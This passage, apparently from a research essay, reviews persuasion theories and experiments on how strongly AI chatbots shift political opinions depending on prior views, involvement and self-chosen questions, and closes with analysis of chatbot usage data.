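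Although it was about razors, this experiment resembles the tenant's situation. The razor group had a personal stake but a weak prior, because Edge didn't exist and nobody had an opinion of it beforehand. The researchers had sorted the arguments by how persuasive other students found them, and the close-shave test was fictitious, like the razor. The stake made the razor group read more critically, but that didn't protect them from these false claims. If anything, they were more impressed by them than students who had less reason to think about them.

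The students knew what makes a good razor, and the advertisement was easy to understand, so they could tell that an attractive colour is a poor reason to buy one. A tenant who knows nothing about housing policy may not recognise an equally poor argument about rent control.

### Rules of thumb

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. Systematic processing means working through the arguments, and heuristic processing means applying a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right", which takes less effort but is less reliable. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, Chaiken (1980) proposed that people work through the arguments when they think it is important to get the answer right.

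In her first experiment, students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator, who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to three terms a year. He gave either two or six arguments, after either praising or insulting undergraduates. Half the students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, and the rest expected a different one. The analysis covers 183 students.

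Students who expected to discuss the topic moved about 1.7 points further on a 15-point scale when they read six arguments instead of two. Among students who expected to discuss another topic, the difference was 0.8 points. A likable administrator added about 1.4 points among students who expected another topic and 0.6 among those who expected this one. The pattern fits the theory, but the statistical support is weak. The tests of whether involvement changed the effects of the arguments and of likability gave p-values of 0.24 and 0.25, so differences at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such experiments even if involvement changed neither effect.

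About ten days later, a researcher telephoned the students with what appeared to be an unrelated opinion survey. For students who had read the likable administrator's views and had no discussion to prepare for, the average shift had fallen from 2.59 to 1.65 points. The involved students showed no clear decline, whichever administrator's views they had read. Chaiken's explanation is that people who have thought about the arguments remember reasons for their new opinion, while people who relied on the speaker have little to support it later.

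Her second experiment tested fewer combinations and gave clearer evidence. She told each of 80 students in Toronto that the three-term system might start in 1981, when it would affect them, or in 1985. They then read either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one argument from a likable speaker. Students who thought the change was years away moved 4.68 points for the likable speaker and 2.18 for the unlikable one. Students who thought it was close moved 2.78 points for the likable speaker and 3.73 for the unlikable one, a difference too small to be statistically clear. Involvement changed the relative success of the two messages, but the design can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the speaker.

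Chaiken's count of arguments may also not measure careful reading at all. Petty and colleagues point out that the number of arguments can itself be a cue, because an uninvolved reader may assume that a long list must contain something worthwhile. This ambiguity is serious for AI persuasion, since participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues may have weighed the AI's many checkable claims or been impressed that there were so many.

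The order of arguments may also be a cue. Krugman (1965) quotes Hovland's finding that order affects people more when they have little desire to understand the subject. If a chatbot lists the case for rent control before the case against it, the order should therefore influence a bored survey participant more than the tenant.

### Three kinds of involvement

By the late 1980s, some studies had found that involvement makes people resist persuasion, while others had found that it makes them responsive to good arguments. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled the experiments and proposed that researchers had been using "involvement" to mean three different things.

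Value-relevant involvement connects an issue to a person's lasting values, which is close to what the Sherifs meant by ego involvement. Outcome-relevant involvement is concern about practical consequences, such as a change of term dates or a free razor. Impression-relevant involvement is concern about how one's opinion looks to other people. Johnson and Eagly found that people with high value-relevant involvement were harder to persuade. High outcome-relevant involvement made people easier to persuade with strong arguments and, less consistently, harder to persuade with weak ones. High impression-relevant involvement made people slightly harder to persuade.

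Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990, in *Involvement and Persuasion*, that separate theories were unnecessary. In their view, any personal connection to an issue makes people think harder about it, whether it involves their values or their money. The studies of value-relevant involvement had mostly compared existing groups, whose members also differed in how much they knew and how firm their opinions were. Those differences could explain the resistance, because people with a firm opinion and plenty of arguments for it will use their extra thinking to defend it.

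The reply identifies a weakness in the evidence, though it doesn't rule out a separate effect of values. The best way to test for one is to assign involvement at random, as the razor experiment did. Researchers can do this for consequences by telling some people that a policy will affect them and others that it won't, but it's much harder to assign people a value at random.

Research on motives gives some independent support for separating the three kinds of involvement. Wood describes work by Chaiken and colleagues that distinguishes the wish to protect one's identity, to make a certain impression and to be accurate, and these motives match the three kinds fairly closely. Someone who wants to be accurate gains nothing by defending a bad argument, so the same amount of effort should lead to a different result than it would in someone protecting their identity.

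The tenant mainly wants an accurate answer, because they could lose money or their flat by voting for the wrong policy. Nobody else is likely to read the conversation, so they have little need to impress anyone. For a participant assigned a question about immigration, nothing depends on reaching the right answer in the next few minutes, but the issue may relate to their values and their party. Calling one of them highly involved and the other uninvolved would miss most of the difference.

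### Caring without knowing

The classic experiments varied how much people cared, but participants knew enough to judge the message. The tenant cares a lot but may not be able to check the answer. In the elaboration likelihood model, this is high motivation with low ability.

The model doesn't come with an equation, but a simple one shows how the two combine. Let m be a person's motivation to think about the arguments and a their ability to do so, both between 0 and 1. Thinking requires both, so the share of their judgement that rests on arguments is m × a, and the rest depends on cues. If Q is the shift they would make from the arguments alone and C the shift they would make from cues alone, then

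shift = m × a × Q + (1 − m × a) × C.

Suppose that cues such as a confident tone are worth 10 points, strong arguments are worth 20, and weak arguments are worth −5 because people who think about them react against them. With invented values for m and a, the shifts are:

| Reader | m | a | Share resting on arguments | Shift, strong arguments | Shift, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with an unfamiliar assigned question | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6% | 10.6 | 9.1 |
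| Tenant with a self-chosen question | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27% | 12.7 | 6.0 |
| Student about to choose a razor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | 18.1 | −2.2 |

The tenant is far more motivated than the participant, yet the shifts are only 2 or 3 points apart. Nearly three quarters of the tenant's judgement still depends on cues, because caring about a question doesn't supply the knowledge needed to judge an answer. If choosing a question changes nothing except motivation, its effect is

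(m when self-chosen − m when assigned) × a × (Q − C).

This is the first bracket of the claim under test, the part of the gap between chosen and assigned questions that comes from choice when people's prior views are weak in both cases. It is positive only if the arguments move people more than the cues do, and it shrinks to zero as people's ability to evaluate the arguments does. On this account, people who can't evaluate the arguments at all should respond in much the same way whether or not they chose the question.

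However, ability includes both following an argument and checking it. Chatbots explain things well, so the tenant may understand every step of an argument about rent control but not notice that a figure is wrong or that an important objection is missing. For such a reader, a is high but a bad argument can look like a good one, much as the close-shave test did to the students. If a rises to 0.9 and the arguments seem strong, the tenant moves 18.1 points and the participant 11.8, so choice adds 6.3 points instead of 2.1, whether or not the arguments are sound.

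Theories of involvement predict that the size of the effect of choosing a question depends on how clearly the AI explains its answer. If the answer is too technical to follow, its length and confidence should influence the person asking. If it's clear, the arguments should influence them, including any slant in the choice of arguments. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking participants to restate the argument afterwards and to identify a planted error.

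In a later version of the heuristic-systematic model, Chaiken and colleagues proposed that people keep thinking until they are as confident as they want to be. A participant with no view on covenant marriage may be content to stay unsure. The tenant has the largest gap between actual and desired confidence, so the model predicts they will use whatever helps, including both arguments and rules of thumb. A fluent, confident answer may make the tenant feel sure too early, and they may stop asking questions when a second source would have been useful.

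Chaiken's second experiment offers a hint of this. Among students who thought the new terms would affect them, those who had read one argument from a likable speaker reported relying more on whether they like a speaker (an average of 10.30 on a 15-point scale) than those who had read five arguments from an unlikable one (7.25). Chaiken tentatively suggested that a single argument had given the first group too little information. In her first experiment, students who rated the administrator as more expert also changed their opinions more, whether or not they were involved. But they gave those ratings after reading the message, so some may have thought him an expert because he had convinced them.

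*Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994) provides stronger evidence. Participants read a description of a telephone answering machine from either a respected consumer magazine or a shop's sales leaflet. Those who thought their opinion would matter a lot largely ignored the source when the arguments were clearly strong or clearly weak. When the arguments were ambiguous, these participants thought about them just as carefully, but the source influenced what they thought. A careful reader can therefore still be influenced by a cue such as the source if the content is hard to judge. The tenant's question is probably of this kind, since the evidence on a housing policy is usually mixed.

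### A test of elaboration with AI

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024 that used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to test whether elaboration makes persuasion more effective. One was about immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and the other was about teachers' political views in the classroom, with 1,819 Americans. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial position.

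Some people read a single message, either generic or tailored to their background and beliefs. Others had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which either argued its case directly or conducted a motivational interview, a counselling technique in which the interviewer offers no arguments and helps people find their own reasons to change. The researchers expected conversation to have larger effects than a single message, because it requires people to engage with the subject, and they expected the motivational interview to have the largest effect.

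Most versions shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. Conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of around 2 points. The motivational interview was often the least effective, and on immigration it had no clear effect. Argyle and colleagues conclude that theories of elaboration may need to be revised or even replaced.

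That conclusion goes beyond what the experiments show. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that more thinking makes the quality of the arguments matter more, not that it always produces more persuasion. The researchers deliberately kept the main arguments similar across conditions, which was the right way to isolate the effect of conversation but left the model's central prediction untested. Participants also started on the opposite side of a divisive issue, so conversation may have prompted both objections and agreement, which could have cancelled out.

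The researchers note that elaboration may require more internal motivation than people have in a randomised experiment. Six turns of typing about an assigned issue may not make anyone think hard. The tenant already has that motivation when the conversation starts. The result is therefore good evidence that interaction alone adds little when people with opposing views discuss an entrenched, assigned issue, but weak evidence about questions they choose themselves.

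### What the theories predict for each combination

The table shows what the three theories predict for each of the four combinations of question and prior opinion. The predictions assume that readers find the AI's arguments strong and that a self-chosen question matters mainly for its consequences.

| | Social judgment theory | Elaboration likelihood model | Heuristic-systematic model |
|---|---|---|---|
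| **Assigned, firm prior** | Little or no shift if the message is far from the person's view | Small shift, because people use what they know to argue back | Small shift, because people are already confident and have little reason to read closely |
| **Assigned, weak prior** | Large shift | Moderate shift that depends on cues such as length and fades within weeks | Moderate shift that depends on rules of thumb and fades within weeks |
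| **Self-chosen, firm prior** | Small shift, and the smallest of all if the issue touches identity | Sometimes a sizeable and lasting shift, but only if the arguments withstand informed criticism | Similar, provided that the person wants to be accurate more than to defend their view |
| **Self-chosen, weak prior** | Large shift | Large and lasting shift if the person can follow the arguments; otherwise it depends on cues and fades | Large shift based on both arguments and cues, and fairly lasting because the person has thought about it |

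All three theories predict a larger shift in the bottom row than in the top row, so a positive result for the main claim would be useful but would do little to explain why it happened. The theories differ more about the effect of choice when the prior is weak in both cases. Social judgment theory gives no reason to expect a difference unless the self-chosen issue touches the person's identity, in which case that person should move less. The other two predict that choice increases persuasion when the arguments seem strong and reduces it when they seem weak. Even if choice has a large effect on how people respond to good and bad answers, a test that mixes the two could find an average near zero, as the razor experiment might have done with a different mix of arguments. To detect this effect, researchers would have to vary the quality of the answers at random.

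The theories also make different predictions about people who choose a question they already have a firm opinion on. If ego involvement makes people reject positions far from their own, these people should be almost impossible to persuade. The dialogues in *Just the Facts* reduced belief in conspiracy theories among people who held them, which fits the other two theories of involvement better. But researchers recruited those believers, and people who go to a chatbot on their own may want support for what they already believe.

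A researcher can separate the effect of arguments from that of cues by making an answer longer without adding reasons, or more confident without adding evidence. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that these changes will have little effect on a tenant who can follow the arguments, while the heuristic-systematic model predicts that they will still have some effect if the evidence is ambiguous. Repeating the comparison with a technical answer and a plain one would show whether the tenant has trouble following the arguments or checking them.

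The theories also conflict with the Bayesian account, in which a large shift in a weak opinion is easy to undo. Under both the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, an opinion should be sturdier if the person worked it out from reasons they remember. Petty and colleagues also found that students' ratings of the razor correlated more strongly with their intention to buy it when they had a stake (0.59 against 0.36), although the difference fell just short of conventional significance. If the same is true of political questions, an opinion the tenant formed with a chatbot could be more likely to decide their vote than one a survey participant formed about an issue they will never think about again.

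## What experiments with assigned questions show

Experiments that assign the question can test whether people with a weak prior change their views more than people with a firm one, as Bayes' rule and the theories of involvement predict. Because no one in them chooses a question, they can't show what difference choosing makes.

The relevant experiments had other purposes, such as comparing AI with human debaters or finding out what makes a model persuasive. They mostly allow comparisons between issues, not between people who differ in how certain they are.

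### Topics few people know

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, chose four political topics that most of their participants knew nothing about. Conservatives tend to support two of them, covenant marriage and unilateralism (a country acting alone in foreign affairs). Liberals tend to support the other two, the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants) and zoning that allows apartment buildings. Each of the 299 participants, split about evenly between Republicans and Democrats, discussed one conservative and one liberal topic with a chatbot.

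The chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions. With every message, the conservative version received a hidden instruction to respond as "a radical right US Republican" who supported or opposed the topic, without using words such as "conservative". The liberal version received the equivalent liberal instruction, and the third was instructed to stay neutral. None of the instructions mentioned persuasion, so the experiment measures the effect of slant.

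Participants had to send at least three messages to learn about the topic. In 80.7 percent of cases, they began by asking what the topic was. They then tended to ask for pros and cons, or for facts such as how many states offer covenant marriages. Only about 6 percent wanted the chatbot's opinion. These conversations look much like the one the tenant might have about rent control, except that participants asked because the experiment required it.

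Before the conversation, participants could answer "I don't know enough to say", which counted as the midpoint of the scale. Fisher and colleagues removed that option afterwards, so everyone who had chosen it had to move at least one step. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted all these new opinions as persuasion. The researchers instead compared each slanted version with the neutral one.

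This made a big difference on the liberal topics. Both Republicans and Democrats became more favourable after talking to the neutral version, and the liberal version had no clear additional effect. The researchers suggest that a conservative who learns about the Lacey Act may like its criminal penalties.

The conservative version did move people on the liberal topics. The odds of a more conservative shift were roughly four times as high as with the neutral version, with log-odds coefficients of 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans. On the conservative topics, Democrats shifted toward both the liberal version (−0.85) and the conservative one (0.98). Republicans shifted toward the liberal version (−0.79), but the conservative version had no clear effect on them (0.19), possibly because they already agreed with it.

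The researchers repeated the analysis without participants who already knew something about their topic and concluded that the results were unchanged. However, one of the five clear effects lost statistical significance. Among Republicans who talked to the liberal version about a conservative topic, the coefficient went from −0.79 (p = 0.03) to −0.88 (p = 0.09). The estimated effect grew slightly but became less certain because only 53 percent of Republicans were left in the analysis.

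The gap between the two slanted versions is a better measure of influence, because it doesn't depend on what the neutral version did.

| Participants and topic | No prior knowledge | Gap, all participants | Gap, those with no prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative topic | 71% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| Republicans, conservative topic | 53% | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Democrats, liberal topic | 75% | 1.43 | 2.28 |
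| Republicans, liberal topic | 66% | 1.22 | 1.98 |

*The gap is the coefficient for the conservative version minus the coefficient for the liberal one, calculated from the results of Fisher and colleagues.*

The average gap is 1.37 for everyone and 1.71 for people with no prior knowledge. The theories predict an increase, but this one comes entirely from the liberal topics, and the groups are too small to establish it. The experiment gives good evidence that slanted answers can influence people who know nothing about a subject, but very little evidence that such people are easier to influence than others.

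The same participants also did a task on familiar subjects, in which they played a mayor dividing leftover money among schools, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They could revise the budget after discussing it with the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut the share for schools by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points and raised the share for schools by 5.0.

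People can have weak priors on particular questions within a subject they know well, so this experiment may not be another case of firm opinions moving. Most people know what schools and the police do and have some idea of how important they are, but few will have a firm view on whether schools should get 30 or 35 percent of the leftover money in an imaginary city. Among participants, 48 percent asked the chatbot what it thought of their allocation.

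### Weak and strong debate topics

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, planned to compare debate topics by how strong people's opinions on them were. They had 60 Americans rate a pool of propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, then selected 30 and sorted them into three clusters of ten by average strength of opinion.

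In the main experiment, 900 people debated for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4, then a leading model and now an old one. Half of the opponents received personal information about the participant, such as age, education and party. The researchers told each participant which side to defend, regardless of their own view, and measured agreement on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

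When GPT-4 had personal information about participants, it was more persuasive than human opponents who lacked that information. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2 percent higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 26.0 to 160.7 percent. This is an odds ratio of 1.812, which means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64 percent (1.812 / 2.812) of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

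The effect remained clear in the weak and medium clusters. In the strong cluster it was +64.2 percent, with an interval from −14.7 to +216.1 percent, which is not statistically significant. This result doesn't show that strong opinions protected people from GPT-4's persuasion, because the interval also includes large positive effects.

Each cluster contains only a third of the debates, so its estimate is about √3, or 1.7, times as uncertain as the overall one (on the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios). At the strong cluster's precision, an effect has to reach about +92 percent to be significant, so even the overall effect of +81.2 percent would not be significant. "Not significant" here means that the cluster was too small to rule out either no effect or an effect twice as large as the overall one.

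If the three clusters average out to the overall result, the weak and medium clusters must average about +90 percent. GPT-4 would then win about 66 percent of the untied comparisons on those topics and 62 percent on the strong ones. The ratio between the two odds ratios is about 1.2, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.6, so GPT-4's advantage could be much larger on the weak and medium topics than on the strong ones, much smaller, or the same.

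Even a clear difference between the clusters would have been hard to interpret, because these figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters rather than with a group that had no debate. For example, if human debaters shifted opinions by 10 points on weak topics and 1 point on strong ones, and GPT-4 shifted them by 14 and 5, GPT-4's advantage would be 4 points in both cases. Yet its effect would be almost three times as large on the weak topics.

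Odds ratios can make weak opinions look harder to move than they are, because they measure a shift relative to how widely the answers vary, and weak opinions usually produce noisier answers. This also affects the table from Fisher and colleagues. Suppose the AI moves everyone 5 points. If the answers of people with firm opinions have a standard deviation of 10 points, their odds rise by about 150 percent. If the answers of people with weak opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, their odds rise by only 57 percent.

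These debates also moved people very little. In every group except the one that faced GPT-4 with personal information, participants on average ended up further toward the side they had been told to defend. They had spent several minutes writing arguments for it, and Salvi and colleagues note that putting a view into words can harden it. GPT-4 with personal information beat the human debaters by 0.36 points on the five-point scale. With an average effect this small, a difference between clusters will be even smaller unless opinions on some topics move a lot.

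The researchers also asked all participants how much they had thought about the proposition before the debate. Splitting participants by their answers would test prior strength better than splitting the propositions.

### Elections and a ballot measure

The largest differences between assigned questions come from the election studies by Lin and colleagues. Their chatbots shifted support for candidates by about 2 to 4 points in the 2024 US presidential race and by about 10 points in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. They shifted opinion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics by 10 to 14 points.

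Salience, meaning how much public attention an issue gets, doesn't seem to fully explain these results. It could explain the difference between the two American contests, because Americans had heard about Donald Trump almost every day for years, whereas many Massachusetts voters had probably given little thought to psychedelics. But national elections in Canada and Poland are also highly salient, and the effects there were close to those on the ballot measure.

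Salience may still matter indirectly, through how much people know. But voters can barely know a candidate even in a heavily covered election. Mark Carney had led Canada's Liberal Party for only seven weeks when Canadians voted, while Trump was the Republican nominee for the third time. Under Bayes' rule, how much voters change their minds depends on how certain they already are about the candidate, and attention to the election is only a rough guide to that certainty.

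The party system could also be responsible. Voters in Canada and Poland can choose among several parties, so they may warm to a second choice more easily than Americans warm to the only serious opponent. Supporting a party in the United States is also closely tied to identity, and that kind of involvement makes people resist persuasion.

The AI may have improved between the American election and the other two. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted opinions by 11.8 points and a version from August 2024 by 8.6. An improvement of that size could explain part of the difference between the elections, but not the result in Massachusetts, where people voted on the same day as in the presidential race.

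Each of these explanations fits at least some of the results, but four contests are too few to tell them apart. Knowing how certain each voter was about the candidates beforehand would help. If Canadians who already had a firm opinion of Carney moved as little as Americans did, the strength of prior opinions would be a good explanation. If they moved about 10 points like everyone else, the reason would have to be something about the country, the parties or the AI.

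### Hundreds of policy issues

When a study covers only a few issues, one unusual issue can decide the result. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* largely avoids this problem by covering 707 issues. Its three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 76,977 British adults and 19 models, mostly older or smaller than those people use today. The average persuasion effect was 9.4 points. One month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

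The researchers chose the first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate and so could rise or fall. The other 697 covered 15 areas of British politics, from immigration and defence to public sector pay. Some came from the polling company YouGov's list of topics and others from GPT-4o, which wrote liberal and conservative policy proposals for each area. The list therefore mixes well-known controversies with proposals that few people will have considered.

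In principle, one could calculate an effect for each issue and check whether obscure issues have larger ones. The second and third experiments had 47,417 participants, or about 68 per issue. Suppose that 58 of them talk to the AI, 10 are in the control group, and their final opinions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for where they started. The standard error of the effect on one issue is then

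20 × √(1/58 + 1/10) ≈ 7 points.

Even if the true effect were 9 points on every issue, the estimated effect would be negative for about one issue in ten and above 18 points for another one in ten. A ranking of issues by persuadability would therefore partly reflect chance.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the 2026 experiment on disclosing a chatbot's purpose, chose its 60 issues from such a ranking. In the earlier data, those issues had shown effects of 10.1 to 21.3 points, after some statistical adjustment. The researchers took four from each policy area rather than the top 60 overall, but even the lowest-ranked of the 60 was above about two thirds of the pool. With no disclosure, the new chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points, near the bottom of the earlier range. Issues that rank highest on noisy estimates usually show smaller effects when tested again. However, the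 new experiment used a different model and shorter conversations, and everyone talked to the persuading chatbot, so the 12.6 points also include any change that would have happened anyway.

In the same experiment, once the statistical model accounts for starting opinions, final opinions vary with a standard deviation of 2.6 points between issues and 19.4 points between people on the same issue. Less than 2 percent of the remaining variation is therefore between issues. The spread between issues would probably be wider without the selection, but most of the variation would almost certainly still be between people.

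The participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were in their opinion and how important the issue was to them. Confidence averaged about 63 and importance about 43. The standard deviations were around 26 and 29 points, so many people were unsure and many others were quite certain. Someone assigned a policy question of this kind may well have a weak prior opinion and little interest in the answer.

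This complicates the contrast with everyday questions. A tenant who asks about rent control may differ from these participants more in motivation than in strength of opinion. If so, much of any extra influence AI has in everyday use would have to come from people choosing their own questions.

### Opponents and people who are unsure

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, people who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for participants as a whole. This is compatible with firm opinions being harder to change, because people who disagree don't necessarily hold firm opinions, and they start further from the AI's position, so they have more room to move.

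The disclosure experiment shows the same pattern in more detail. In the group that received no disclosure, the researchers' model predicts a final opinion of

27.7 + 0.70 × starting opinion.

A person who starts at 20 is expected to move up about 22 points, to 42, while one who starts at 80 is expected to move up about 4, to 84. Some of this is regression to the mean, but the size of that part is unknown because the experiment had no group without a persuasive conversation. People who started out less supportive also reported more counterarguing (looking for flaws and thinking of objections), but this evidently didn't stop opponents from moving toward the AI's position.

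This result does not fit easily with social judgment theory, which predicts little or no shift when a message is far from a person's view. The theory could still hold for firm opponents if most of those who shifted had given a low rating without caring much about the issue.

### When a personal characteristic makes no difference

If prior strength matters, it should be a moderator of AI persuasion, meaning a characteristic that changes the size of the effect. Several experiments have looked for moderators and found little, but some of these tests could not have found one.

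Fisher and colleagues report that recognising the chatbot's slant didn't reduce its influence, and that people who said they knew a lot about AI were slightly less affected. But they added each characteristic to their model only as a separate variable, which shows whether people with that characteristic shifted in a different direction overall. Testing whether the slant affected those people less requires an interaction, a term that lets the effect of the slant differ between people with and without the characteristic. The model had no such term, so it doesn't test either finding. Participants were also asked about the slant after the conversation, which may have influenced whether they said they had noticed it.

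Even with the right statistical model, comparing two effects takes a very large sample. Estimating the difference between them takes about four times as many people as estimating one effect with the same precision. If the difference is half the size of the overall effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many people as detecting the overall effect with the same reliability. An experiment just large enough to show that the AI persuades people at all will usually miss such a difference.

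Political interest and news consumption are also poor substitutes for prior strength, because they describe a person across all issues, whereas a prior concerns one question. Somebody who reads three newspapers a day may have a settled view on defence spending and never have heard of the Lacey Act. Even if interested and uninterested people changed their views by the same amount, people could still change their views less on the issues they are sure about.

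In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some models received information about the participant, which in some conditions included how confident they were and how important they found the issue. Across all methods, this personalisation made the AI only 0.43 points more persuasive, so knowing how sure someone is doesn't help an AI much to find a better argument. Sure and unsure people may still differ in how persuadable they are, because the same argument can be the best available for both and move one of them much further.

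### What a comparison between issues can establish

The sample size for a comparison between issues is the number of issues, no matter how many people take part. If the real effects of an AI vary between issues with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, as in the disclosure experiment, two issues picked at random will typically differ by about 3.7 points (2.6 × √2), even with unlimited participants and even if prior strength has no influence. The gap of 6 to 8 points between the American election and the other two is large by that standard, but not large enough to rule out ordinary differences between contests.

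More issues reduce this uncertainty, but they don't remove systematic differences between obscure and famous ones.

| Difference between issues | How it can look like the effect of a weak prior |
|---|---|
| Party positions | People know where their party stands on a famous issue and may reject the other side's arguments for that reason |
| Familiar arguments | People have already heard the best arguments on a famous issue, so the AI has less to add |
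| Strength of the case | A law against wildlife trafficking may simply be easier to defend than a cut in the minimum wage |
| Starting opinions | On an obscure issue more people start in the middle, with room to move either way |
| Selection | Researchers may pick obscure issues because they produced large shifts before |

Familiarity with the arguments is the hardest of these to separate from prior strength, because hearing arguments is one of the main ways opinions become firm. A tenant who has heard every argument about rent control will have a strong prior and will also learn nothing from the chatbot. Researchers could ask people after the conversation which of the AI's arguments were new to them. If confident people move as far as others when the arguments are new, then people resist persuasion on famous issues mainly because they have heard the arguments before.

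Chatbots can change people's views even on entrenched issues. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, they produced sizeable shifts on immigration and the minimum wage. A slanted GPT-3.5 also influenced people on topics they knew little about, so influence doesn't require a recent model or an instruction to persuade. But the experiments don't provide a usable estimate of how much the effect differs between firm and weak priors. Estimates based on the elections and the ballot measure range from zero to about 10 points, depending on which two contests one compares.

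Comparing people on the same issue would give a better estimate, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* may already have the data for it. The researchers collected confidence ratings in the second and third experiments and published their replication materials. If the control group answered the confidence question too, one could fit the following model for person i and issue j:

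final opinion = aⱼ + bⱼ × AI + c × confidence + d × (AI × confidence) + e × starting opinion.

AI is 1 for people who talked to the persuading chatbot and 0 for the control group. Each issue has its own b, which accounts for anything that makes opinions on that issue easy or hard to change, such as party positions or the strength of the case. The coefficient of interest, d, measures how much the persuasion effect changes with a person's confidence within an issue. If weak priors make people easier to persuade, d should be negative.

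There are too few control participants to estimate b well for each of the 697 issues alone, so the analysis would have to estimate the separate values of b jointly, for example by treating them as draws from a common distribution. It should also allow confidence to matter differently for people who start out for and against the proposal, since confident people tend to be nearer the ends of the scale. Confidence isn't randomly assigned, so confident people may also differ from others in education or in how much they trust AI.

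Despite these problems, the estimate would draw on tens of thousands of people and hundreds of issues, far more than any comparison of a few topics could. If d were near zero with a narrow confidence interval, a weak prior would be unlikely to explain much of any extra influence AI has in everyday use. A clearly negative d would support using unfamiliar assigned issues to study persuasion when people know little.

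## What people ask chatbots and how the answers move them

Researchers could test whether strength of opinion affects persuasion by comparing confident and unsure people on the same assigned issue, but everyone in that comparison would be discussing the issue because a researcher told them to. People who open a chatbot at home do so for their own reasons, and the companies that run the chatbots have records of what they ask.

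### What people bring to a chatbot

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had an AI model sort one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, so that no researcher had to read them. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29 percent of messages, and information-seeking and writing made up about 24 percent each. Practical guidance is tailored to the user, such as a training plan for a marathon, while information is the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times. Information-seeking had grown from 14 percent a year earlier, and writing had fallen from 36 percent.

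The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49 percent asked for information or advice, 40 percent asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11 percent only expressed a thought or feeling. The tenant's question about rent control belongs in the first group. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses a year later, and asking was still the largest category outside work.

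People don't choose many of these questions for themselves. About a tenth of the messages in 2025 asked for tutoring or teaching, where a teacher may have set the question, and about 27 percent related to paid work. Many other questions, such as how long to boil an egg, don't involve an opinion that a chatbot could change.

Questions about what to do are closer to the tenant's question. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with different users in March and April 2026. In about 6 percent of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health (27 percent of these conversations), work (26 percent), relationships (12 percent) or money (11 percent). This share is much smaller than the share of practical guidance on ChatGPT, at least partly because Anthropic's narrower definition left out questions about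 facts and general opinions. Health care also accounts for more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages globally, according to an OpenAI figure cited in Open Minds' *More Than 5% Of All ChatGPT Messages Globally Are About Health Care*.

Political questions are rarer. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data in the newsletter Free Systems, found that politics made up about half a percent of Americans' conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations ended in an explanation, more than a fifth in an analysis or summary, and only 3 percent in advice or a recommendation.

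An explanation can change an opinion without recommending anything, as the slanted answers did in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues. So although the newsletter concludes that people aren't yet getting political advice from AI, we can't infer much from the 3 percent figure about how often a chatbot could influence someone's politics.

Some of the people asking probably have a vote coming up. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share of chatbot use rose from about 0.4 percent in April to 0.5 percent in May, but it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. One reader commented under the analysis that they use chatbots for county council elections and ballot questions that get little news coverage.

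Topic labels can also hide political influence. If someone asks whether fluoride in tap water is safe, a classifier will probably label the question as health, but the answer may determine how that person votes on adding fluoride to the local supply.

The best figures on news use come from the Reuters Institute's (2026) survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its yearly report on digital news. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent use a chatbot for news every week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, but only 1 percent call AI their main source. Press Gazette notes that use isn't rising in Britain or the United States. Of those who get news this way, 42 percent ask follow-up questions and 33 percent ask how reliable a news source is. The chatbot's answers about reliability may influence which other sources people believe, and so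 how much those sources can correct its answers later.

### What the logs leave out

None of these records contains the person's prior opinion. A tenant with no view on rent control and a landlord looking for arguments against it can both type "does rent control work?", and a classifier will give the two messages the same label. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their categories often describe the user's intent, which nobody observes directly.

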